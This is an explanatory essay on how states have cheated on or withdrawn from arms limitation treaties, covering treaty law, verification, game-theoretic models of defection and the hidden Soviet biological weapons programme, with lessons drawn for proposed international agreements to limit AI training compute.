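# Cheating and withdrawal in arms limitation treaties, and what they suggest for agreements to slow AI

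## What is the difference between cheating on a treaty and leaving it?

In an arms limitation treaty, states accept a ceiling or a ban on a type of weapon because their rivals accept it too. Since the 1920s, governments have negotiated such limits on battleships, biological weapons, missile defences and nuclear missiles, among other things. Some signatories later resumed arming. A few did so in secret while claiming to comply, and others announced that they were leaving.

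The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page of the United Nations disarmament office, parties undertake in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The Soviet government joined it and served as one of its three depositaries (the governments that receive the official papers), but ran a large secret weapons programme without ever giving notice of withdrawal.

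On 29 December 1934, Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, delivered a note to end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the battleship fleets of five powers. In the note, which *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reprints, Japan relied on Article XXIII of the treaty and gave 31 December 1936 as the treaty's last day in force. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the "ratio system", under which it could have three tons of battleship for every five that the United States or Britain had. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1934), expressed "genuine regret" but did not dispute Japan's right to leave. According to a telegram in the files of the U.S. Department of State, Japan had "a legal right to" leave the naval treaty but acted illegally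 when it breached the Nine Power Treaty, a separate 1922 agreement about China.

Cheating and leaving are both defection, meaning a move from restraint to arming, but they affect the other parties differently. After Saito's note, the American and British governments had two years' warning, after which they had no more obligations than Japan did. The other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had no warning that the Soviet Union was ignoring the ban, and they remained bound by it and continued to observe it.

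Researchers now study these episodes for what they suggest about agreements to slow AI, in which states would commit to cap or pause the training of the most capable AI models. Most proposals would limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For instance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring of those above 10^22. No such agreement exists, so there is no direct evidence on whether one would hold. The nearest evidence comes from limits on weapons, where rivals also had to give up something useful and worry that the other side had not. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys the Washington Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, among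 others, for precedents on how an AI agreement might end. Training runs differ from battleships in ways that could make this analogy fail.

### Violation, withdrawal, suspension and expiry

A state violates a treaty when it breaches the treaty's limits, usually in secret, while remaining a party. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clear example.

Withdrawal means leaving a treaty by the procedure the treaty itself provides, usually after a notice period. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty this way. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*. The administration wanted to be rid of the treaty's limits but, unlike a state that cheats, said it would keep to them until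 it had left. In July 2001, a Pentagon review group found that planned missile-defence tests could violate the treaty, and the deputy secretary of defense replied that the Pentagon would postpone or change the tests if there was no deal with Russia.

A party that suspends a treaty stops carrying out its obligations for a time, though the treaty still exists. Suspension can remove most of the value of a notice period. On 2 February 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States suspended its participation in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and gave notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own participation the same day. Neither government treated the treaty as binding during the six months before it lapsed on 2 August.

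A treaty with an end date can expire without anyone deciding to end it. Article 23 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930, shown in a page image from the National Library of New Zealand, set an end date of 31 December 1936. The treaty lapsed on that day, except for its rules on submarine warfare. The parties had agreed to keep those rules without a time limit, and lagen.nu's *Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armaments* notes that they stayed in force.

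The Washington Treaty ended on the same day as the London one, but through Japan's notice rather than by expiring. Hull spoke of a right "not to renew" it, but it needed no renewal. Under Article XXIII, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the treaty would run until 31 December 1936 and then continue indefinitely, until two years after some party gave notice. Without Saito's note, the limits would have carried on into 1937. Unusually, one party's notice ended the treaty for all five. Strictly, then, Japan terminated the treaty rather than withdrawing from it, but the case belongs with the withdrawals because Japan used the exit that the text provided.

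Governments do not always agree on whether a state has cheated on a treaty or left it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Whether North Korea's later weapons violated the treaty depends on whether the withdrawal was valid, because a state that has left the treaty has no duties under it.

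### How treaties end in law

Both the treaty's own exit clause and the general law of treaties apply. States wrote down the general law in 1969 in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The convention cannot govern what Japan did in 1934, because treaties do not normally apply to the past (Article 28), but it still supplies the standard vocabulary.

Under Article 54 of the convention, a party may leave a treaty in conformity with the treaty's provisions, or at any time if all the parties consent. In arms treaties since the 1970s, the usual provision is a supreme-interests clause. Article XV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) is typical. A party may withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give six months' notice and include a statement of those events.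 The words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the departing state, and neither the other party nor a court has to agree with its reasons.

The Washington Treaty had different terms for withdrawal. Japan did not have to cite extraordinary events or explain its decision, but it had to give two years' notice. A notice period gives the other parties time to rearm or to persuade the leaver to stay, since Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect. The period offers less protection if the leaver can build quickly once the limits end.

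If a treaty has no exit clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The party must give at least twelve months' notice.

What if another party cheats? Article 60 deals with material breach, which it defines as a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not allow, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate the treaty or suspend it, in whole or in part. With more parties the options are these:

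- The other parties, if they are unanimous, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards the offender alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any other party may suspend its own obligations if the breach "radically changes the position of every party".

The last of these fits arms limits well, because one state's hidden arsenal can threaten all the others at once. But under all of them, a breach does not end the treaty automatically. The injured parties can choose to stay in, as the United States did for years after it found a Soviet radar that broke the ABM Treaty. Under Article 45, however, a state loses the right to rely on a breach if, once aware of the facts, it acts as though it accepts that the treaty is still in force. A state that does want to act on a breach must give its reasons in writing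 under Article 65 and, except in cases of special urgency, allow the others three months to object.

Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, applies only under narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot invoke a change that its own breach caused. For an AI agreement, Finke suggests that the article might apply if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had. That seems doubtful, because states that worry about this from the start can hardly claim later that they did not foresee it. They would do better to list it in the exit clause as a ground for withdrawal.

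### How parties check on each other

The law of breach is of little use to a state that does not know a breach has happened. The detection lag is the time between the first violation and when another party has enough evidence to act. Its length depends largely on how the parties check compliance.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, used from outside the other side's territory. In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to rely on them and not to interfere with them or defeat them through deliberate concealment. Other parts of the treaty can be checked this way. Article VI, for example, required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the national territory and face outward, and a satellite can photograph a large radar's position and direction.

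Data exchange means that each party declares what it has. The Washington powers had to report the keel date, displacement and main dimensions of each replacement battleship or aircraft carrier, but the treaty gave nobody the right to board the ship and measure it. Declarations alone catch only careless cheats, but other methods can be used to check whether the declarations are true.

On-site inspection lets foreign officials enter weapons sites. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 as the first arms control treaty between Washington and Moscow with such intrusive checks. The treaty text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), combines all three methods. Each side listed its missiles and sites as of 1 November 1987 and updated the list every six months.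 Inspectors first checked the opening figures, then watched the destruction of the missiles, 2,692 of them according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Each side could also inspect the other's missile bases and support sites twenty times a year for the first three years, while missiles were still being destroyed, then fifteen times a year for five years and ten times a year for another five. In addition, American inspectors could continuously monitor the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors could do the same at Magna in Utah. The inspections ended in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty entered into force. The ban on the missiles had no end date, so for its last eighteen years the parties had to check compliance without a right to inspect.

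Human sources (defectors, agents and whistleblowers) matter most where there is little to photograph. A vat that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons, even to a visitor. Defectors supplied much of what Western governments learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher and colleagues include whistleblowers and interviews among the checks in their draft AI agreement.

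Parties to a treaty also need a way to pursue suspicions of cheating. The two missile treaties each set up a consultative commission, a standing body where the parties could raise compliance questions in private. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention could consult one another or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

| Treaty | Parties | What it limited | Means of checking | Exit clause | How defection came |
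|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (signed 6 February 1922, in force 17 August 1923) | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers; size and guns of warships; new Pacific fortifications | Data exchange | Two years' notice, with no effect before the end of 1936; ends the treaty for all | Withdrawal: Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 |
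| Biological Weapons Convention (opened for signature 10 April 1972, in force 26 March 1975) | 189 states today | All biological and toxin weapons | No inspections; consultation, or complaint to the Security Council | Supreme interests, three months' notice | Violation: the secret Soviet programme |
| ABM Treaty (signed 26 May 1972, in force 3 October 1972) | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Defences against long-range missiles; siting of early-warning radars | National technical means; consultative commission | Supreme interests, six months' notice | Violation: the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. Withdrawal: the United States, effective 13 June 2002 |
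| INF Treaty (signed 8 December 1987, in force 1 June 1988) | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means, data exchange, inspections until 2001; consultative commission | Supreme interests, six months' notice | Violation: a Russian cruise missile, by the American account. Withdrawal: the United States, effective 2 August 2019 |

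Moscow broke the limits of both missile treaties and the United States later left both, but it gave different reasons for leaving. In 2018 President Trump cited Russian noncompliance as a key reason for leaving the INF Treaty. President Bush said he was leaving the ABM Treaty because the United States wanted to test missile defences that the treaty did not allow. Moscow had agreed more than a decade earlier to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, which had violated the treaty.

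## When does a state gain more by cheating or leaving than by complying?

A government that has signed an arms treaty can keep complying, cheat in secret or leave. Political scientists often analyse this choice as a repeated game, a model in which the same players face the same decision repeatedly and care about the future as well as the present.

Suppose that a state gets a benefit of c per period from complying. If it cheats, it gets a larger benefit, g, per period while it arms and its rivals hold back. Once the rivals respond, the treaty collapses, everyone arms, and the state gets p per period from then on. The rivals take L periods to respond, including the time they need to detect the cheating and decide what to do. L includes the decision time because detection alone does not harm a cheater, as the strategist Fred Iklé pointed out in 1961. The state values a benefit one period away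 at d times the same benefit today, where d is between 0 and 1.

A state that complies for ever collects c + cd + cd² + …, which adds up to c/(1 − d). A state that cheats collects g for L periods, worth g(1 − d^L)/(1 − d), and then p for ever, worth p·d^L/(1 − d) today. Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) turns them into per-period averages, and cheating pays when

g(1 − d^L) + p·d^L > c

The left side is a weighted average of g and p. The longer the rivals take to respond, the more weight falls on g.

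The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real treaty. Let c = 3, g = 5, p = 1 and d = 0.9. Cheating then pays when 5 − 4(0.9^L) is more than 3, or when 0.9^L is below 0.5. Since 0.9^L is 0.53 when L is 6 and 0.48 when L is 7, the state gains by cheating only if it can expect at least seven periods without a response.

A less patient government needs less time to gain from cheating. With d at 0.8, cheating beats complying from L = 4. The threshold is also L = 4 if d is unchanged but the treaty's collapse is less painful, with p at 2 instead of 1. If the rivals can make the collapse worse (p = 0), the threshold rises to L = 9. They can do this without arming. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, counts any response that hurts the cheater enough as a punishment, including sanctions, a withheld loan or exclusion from some other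 agreement.

A state that leaves lawfully gives up the secret head start it would get by cheating. If it must keep complying for N periods after giving notice, it gets c(1 − d^N) + p·d^N, which is more than c only if p is more than c. The notice period therefore delays the change but does not affect whether the state gains by leaving. In the example p is 1 and c is 3, so the state should stay. It should leave if the treaty loses enough of its value, or if its leaders stop expecting open competition to be worse than restraint. Weisiger (2024) makes a related argument in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, that today's great powers show little interest in new limits partly because their leaders have had no scare like the Cuban missile crisis and do not think that failing to agree will harm them much.

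A state that prefers an open arms race to the treaty would do even better by cheating first and racing later, as long as g is greater than p. In this game, then, a state leaves openly only if it cannot hide the weapon, as might be the case with a battleship under construction, or if being caught would hurt it more than leaving.

### If the cheater wins a lasting lead

In the calculations so far, the cheater loses its advantage as soon as the others respond. Suppose instead that three undetected periods of cheating give it a lead that the others cannot close, and that its payoff is then 4 per period forever, even after the others start arming. The table gives the average payoff from cheating in each case, again with made-up numbers. The payoff from complying is 3 per period.

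| Periods before a response (L) | No lasting lead | Lasting lead after three periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 2.08 | 4.27 |
| 6 | 2.87 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3.09 | 4.52 |
| 10 | 3.61 | 4.65 |

A state now gains more by cheating than by complying when L is 3 or more, instead of 7 or more, so monitoring that cut the lag from ten periods to four would deter an ordinary cheater but not this one. The other states have to respond before the cheater wins the lead, because after that the threat that they will rearm no longer leaves it worse off than if it had complied. Lawful withdrawal can also become attractive, because a state that can win such a lead after leaving openly may have a payoff above c outside the treaty.

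### Why not simply inspect more?

The game takes L as given, but states could shorten it by letting in each other's inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom do this because inspectors also learn other things. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Often, any monitoring that reveals enough to assure the other side of compliance also reveals enough to endanger the inspected state.

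Coe and Vaynman model a state that might arm and a rival that might monitor it. In each period the rival either takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or counter-arming, or offers a settlement of their disputes. The state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in arms. Investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, the rival knows at once and has to offer better terms from then on. If it fails, the rival still notices the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when the state has opened itself to monitoring. The rival never gets a false alarm.

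Without a deal, the state arms, and the rival either puts up with it or fights back. Both courses waste resources. A deal saves a surplus S, which the rival can hand to the state as concessions in return for restraint. In what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, the rival relies on its own spies and satellites, and the state will comply if

d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k

where G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The left side is the surplus the state stands to lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating comes to light, either because the weapons appear or because the rival notices the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost. For a given temptation, there is some minimum τ below which no closed deal can hold.

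If spies and satellites fall short of that minimum, the state can open itself to inspection. A similar inequality then applies with a higher τ, but the rival must also not learn so much from the inspections that it would rather attack or out-arm the state than keep the deal. This puts a ceiling on τ, and an open deal is possible only if that ceiling is at or above the minimum.

Both limits depend on the weapon and on the state. Warships are large and look different from civilian goods, so they are easier to limit without inspectors than equally powerful cyber weapons. A ban on producing fissile material (the explosive core of a nuclear weapon) needs inspections at a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into bombs would need them at many military bases, where a small team could pass off its work as conventional explosives testing. Inspection is also safer for a country with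 a free press and civilian-owned facilities, because such a country has fewer secrets near the sites inspectors would visit.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection reveals only whether a state is complying, a deal is always possible, even if the state could quickly build a decisive weapon and the rival would be slow to respond. With good enough monitoring, the rival learns of cheating immediately and is no worse off than if it had never made the deal. This result differs from the example of the lasting lead because the assumptions differ. The example fixed c, the reward for compliance, but in Coe and Vaynman's model the rival can raise that reward by making concessions. The model also assumes periods so short that a state is unlikely to finish arming within one. If a state could win a decisive lead between inspections, the result might not hold.

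### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. They argue that neither kind of deal was possible with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had possessed chemical and biological weapons, had come close to a nuclear one and still had the experts. The United States could not rely on its intelligence to catch a new programme. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Only very intrusive inspections would have reassured the United States, which was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors who investigated the programmes would also learn about his security.

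Much of this evidence comes from work by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to its presidential palaces, the security office or similar sites. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996.

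The case is persuasive for the later years. In the early 1990s, however, Iraq had programmes to hide, so it had at least two motives for resisting. Iraq also planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off, but that is true only if Washington would have settled for disarmament while Saddam stayed in power.

Their evidence from between the world wars is that the great powers limited large warships but not air or land forces. They could limit the ships without inspections because ships took years to build and spies could count them. The British Admiralty thought in 1932 that "large excess would be readily detected". Aircraft and armies were harder to limit because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and conscription produced reserves. Inspections could have helped, since Britain and France both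 thought the Allies' supervision of German disarmament after 1919 had worked. But Britain did not want inspectors to see how low its own arms stocks were, because if France found out, it might stop trusting Britain's promise in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to protect it from Germany. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

Monitoring of the ships was far from perfect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom report in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent over its announced size. The United States missed most of Japan's violations. Coe and Vaynman can reply that governments considered small excesses marginal and that nobody could hide a whole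 extra battleship. That is a fair answer, but it means that compliance depended on whether the other parties could detect a violation.

Coe and Vaynman note that the powers could also have limited air and land forces by banning all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military. Inspectors would not then have needed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, but the ban would have badly harmed the civilian economy. Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover deals of this kind.

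Coe and Vaynman begin their Cold War evidence with a 1951 estimate in which the CIA warned that the more thorough the inspections were, "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". They then compare negotiations that failed with similar ones that succeeded. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' missiles and bombers, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that inspecting production facilities was not in their interest either. By the time of SALT I, the strategic arms agreement of 1972, satellites had made inspections unnecessary for some purposes. Satellites could detect launchers but not count the missiles themselves, so negotiators limited silos and submarines instead. In their online appendix, however, Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer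 weapons than the United States, which gave it a reason to refuse whatever the inspection terms were.

The other comparison is between two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles. In the 1980 to 1983 round, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America, and critics called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets into a cereal factory. In the 1985 to 1987 round, the two sides agreed on narrower checks. The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 in the same plant as the SS-25, which it could keep. The two missiles had the same first stage but different second stages, so American engineers devised a scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage without opening the missile's canister.

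Soviet leaders had also changed their minds. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how disorganised Soviet divisions were. His political colleagues overruled him because they had decided that the military was mainly hiding its incompetence. The scanner may therefore have mattered less than Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to embarrass his generals. Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on memoirs and public statements for the Soviet side because few internal records are available.

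Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't show how often the trade-off prevented a deal. They judge its severity largely from what officials said during the negotiations they want to explain, and an official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always cite the risk of spying. The Biological Weapons Convention is also hard for the theory to explain. It has no inspections and bans something that satellites can hardly see, so by their reasoning it should not have been viable, yet states signed it. The theory fits this case better if a deal counts only when both sides actually restrain themselves, because the Soviet Union never did.

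### Does high compliance mean that treaties work?

Most states keep most of their treaties, usually without much threat of punishment. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues place in the "managerial school", concluded that enforcement matters little. In their view, states break treaties mainly because of ambiguous terms, a lack of capacity to comply or changed circumstances. Their remedy is to talk, give technical help and make behaviour more transparent.

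Downs and colleagues reply that states choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may only show that treaties ask little. They give the example of a school board member who finds that orchestras still make few mistakes after the board has cut their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. To judge what compliance shows, we need to know a treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

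A repeated game about tariffs shows why the depth of a treaty's cuts matters. Two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and a discount factor of 0.95. To support a 5 per cent cut, each must threaten to suspend cooperation for two periods after a violation. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to end cooperation for ever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent. A state that cheats must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained, but the punishment does not have to match the harm done to the victim.

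Downs and colleagues find that many American arms agreements since 1945 were shallow. SALT I froze long-range missile launchers at roughly the existing level. SALT II cut launchers and bombers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent, much as both sides had planned. We can learn little from compliance with such terms about whether states would accept real sacrifices. A limit on AI training would be deep if it stopped leading developers from building the models they had planned, and the good general record of treaties would be weak evidence that such a limit would hold.

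Downs and colleagues concede that the INF Treaty and the agreements that cut conventional forces in Europe and long-range nuclear weapons are exceptions, because they were deep but had little formal enforcement. They suggest that these treaties may only look deep, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons disappeared. This explanation fits the later agreements better than the INF Treaty, which Gorbachev signed four years before the Soviet Union ended.

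Downs later found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. This fits the argument but does not prove that enforcement produced compliance, because states that already meant to comply may have been more willing to accept penalties.

Even if states join only the treaties they expect to keep, joining may still make them behave better. Researchers have tested this on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, under which members promise not to restrict certain payments abroad. Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that the estimate must account for why states sign, and her correction reduced it to 13 points. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*,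 objected that much of the reduction came from other choices in von Stein's statistical model. They compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed and found an effect close to the original estimate.

Even on the lower estimate, the treaty itself has some effect. Simmons and Hopkins attribute this effect to reputation, because a government that has publicly committed itself loses more by going back on its word. Concern for reputation should restrain a state from leaving openly or cheating visibly. It is a weaker restraint on a state that expects to arm in secret for years. Statistical studies of arms treaties can include only the violations that somebody discovered.

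## How was the Soviet biological weapons programme hidden?

The Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it took effect in March 1975, and about fifteen years passed before another government had solid evidence. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) traces the programme to a secret decree of 1928. Britain closed its programme in the 1950s, and the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 1971 and 1972, while Soviet diplomats were negotiating the ban, the Soviet leadership decided to expand its programme.

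### A ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons. The 1972 Convention bans possessing them or transferring them to others, and requires states to destroy existing weapons or convert them to peaceful purposes, according to UNODA's summary. Article I covers germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, as well as the equipment for using them as weapons. A bacterium that is legal in a vaccine laboratory can therefore be illegal in a weapons plant.

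Britain's first draft of the Biological Weapons Convention, submitted in July 1969, included verification and a ban on weapons research. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, says in lecture slides posted by the University of Maryland that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both when they negotiated the final text. Member states could then only consult each other or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself. When the Soviet Union ratified the Convention in February 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

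In 1987 the parties added an annual exchange of information, but it is politically, not legally, binding and many states do not take part. The Soviet submissions described a purely defensive programme.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet government hid biological weapons work inside Biopreparat, a state pharmaceutical organisation it set up in 1973–74. *Biopreparat* (Bartolome, 2022) dates the organisation's founding to 1971, when scientists proposed expanding the programme. Biopreparat's main job was to develop weapons for the Ministry of Defence, which its managers called "the Customer". About 15 per cent of its institutes' work was civilian, according to Leitenberg, which helped explain the institutes to people living nearby.

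The Defence Ministry's 15th Directorate, which operated under the cover name Post Office Box A-1968, set the programme's tasks. It also ran three military institutes, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Within Biopreparat, an institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, worked on bacteria, and the Vector institute in Siberia worked on viruses. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan developed methods of mass production. The Ministry of Agriculture ran a parallel programme for weapons against crops and livestock.

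Each institute had cover stories, which insiders called legends. The "open legend" was that the institute did civilian work. People who needed a better explanation heard the "closed legend", that it was secretly developing defences against biological attack. Only staff with the highest clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, about 30 of 4,200 employees had this clearance.

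The closed legend was plausible because the Soviet Union also had a real defence programme, codenamed Problem 5. Much of its work took place in the anti-plague system, a network of public health institutes that guarded against dangerous diseases. Zilinskas explains that a provincial official who became curious about a Biopreparat laboratory would hear that its research was defensive and therefore secret. The anti-plague institutes also had to tell Biopreparat and the military about especially virulent strains collected in the field, though most of their scientists knew nothing about the weapons programme they were supplying.

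It is less clear how many people inside Biopreparat were fooled. Zilinskas believes that most of the scientists and technicians did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. But Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, remarked that only an infant could have failed to understand it. Many people probably guessed and had good reason not to ask. In every institute, two departments of the KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled the records and all communications.

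The authorities also withheld information about the treaty. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, reported that the Convention had entered into force but did not print Article I or Article II. Scientists at the military institutes learned of the ban, but their superiors told them that the Americans were ignoring it. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the ban.

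### How large was it?

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, carried two identity documents, one showing his army rank and the other describing him as a civilian employee. His memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), counts more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan, and Leitenberg gives a similar number. Alibek says that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. The tonnages are harder to confirm than the sites because the official archives are closed.

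Several of the programme's sites were reserve plants, which the government would activate to make weapons in wartime. Alibek recalls that officers asked him in 1988 how long it would take to prepare anthrax for a set of long-range missiles. He answered that it would take ten to fourteen days with the existing equipment. With such plants, the Soviet Union could have destroyed its whole stockpile and still been able to make new weapons quickly.

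Alibek's account of the missiles is doubtful. He says a general told him of a decision to arm the SS-18, a ten-warhead missile, with disease agents. Leitenberg objects that the claim does not appear in the records of Alibek's debriefings and that American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed. He and Zilinskas conclude in their 2012 history, which FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises, that nobody ever completed or tested such a system. They interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists. Alibek managed laboratories and production, so his evidence on them deserves more weight than his evidence on missile plans, which he heard about from others.

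Leitenberg does accept that there were cluster bombs and spray tanks for medium-range aircraft. The bomblets in the cluster bombs closely resembled an American design that the Pentagon had declassified in the 1970s. The stockpile held only older types of germs, none of them genetically modified. Scientists had tested engineered strains and had them ready by 1990, when the programme was already shrinking.

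### Why did the Soviet Union cheat?

In 1971 the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and three fellow scientists proposed expanding the programme, writing to the Communist Party's Central Committee that molecular genetics could produce weapons that older methods could not. Leitenberg thinks they mainly wanted money for their own research, which had to compete with other fields. The proposal also appealed to the government, which was anxious about Western progress in biotechnology. The military was less keen and went on using traditional methods alongside the new ones.

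The Soviet leaders may have agreed to break a treaty they were about to sign partly because the United States had just given up its own biological weapons, which offered the Soviet Union a chance of a lasting advantage. There was also little risk of being caught. Lobbying by scientists does not explain the decision, since scientists can ask for money in any country. Leitenberg cites Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, as evidence that the foreign minister and the military intended to deceive the other parties from the start.

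These are good conditions for cheating in the repeated game of the last section. But the game also assumes that the state gains something while it cheats, and it is hard to say what the Soviet Union gained. Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish whom the weapons were for or when the military would have used them. Leitenberg describes a huge research and production effort with weak means of delivery. By his account, the 15th Directorate, the Military-Industrial Commission (which oversaw all Soviet weapons development) and two or three party officials made policy for themselves. The institutes and directorates gained budgets, buildings and careers, but the programme may have been a loss for the country as a whole even before anyone discovered it.

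Many participants believed, or said they believed, that the United States was cheating too. The KGB occasionally briefed Biopreparat's scientists on the American threat but never showed them any evidence. As late as 1990, Lev Zaikov, the Central Committee secretary in charge of the defence industry, told Mikhail Gorbachev that the Americans had their own programme.

American intelligence had encouraged this belief. From about 1965 to the middle of 1971, American agencies passed false information to the Soviet Union through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer they had recruited, and through others. At first they wanted to mislead Moscow about which germs the United States was developing. After the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they added the story that it had secretly kept an offensive programme. In mid-1971 the FBI described the operation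 to a group of State Department officials. One of them saw the danger and alerted the National Security Council, and the operation ended. Whether the Americans ever sent a correction is unknown.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake", and according to FAS they think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. But the evidence that it influenced the decision of 1971–72 is weak. Leitenberg found no trace of it in the available Politburo papers or in any account of the scientists' memorandum, and no former Soviet insider he asked had heard of it. The defence ministry's files might contain stronger evidence, but they are closed. After converting its weapons laboratory at Fort Detrick to other work, the United States invited senior Soviet officials to visit, and they treated the offer with disdain. They might have shown more interest if they had been worried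 about a hidden American programme. The supposed American cheating seems to have helped justify the work to staff more than it motivated the leadership.

### From Sverdlovsk to the defectors

Western governments knew little about the programme during the 1970s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on it from that decade as "meager and often of dubious value".

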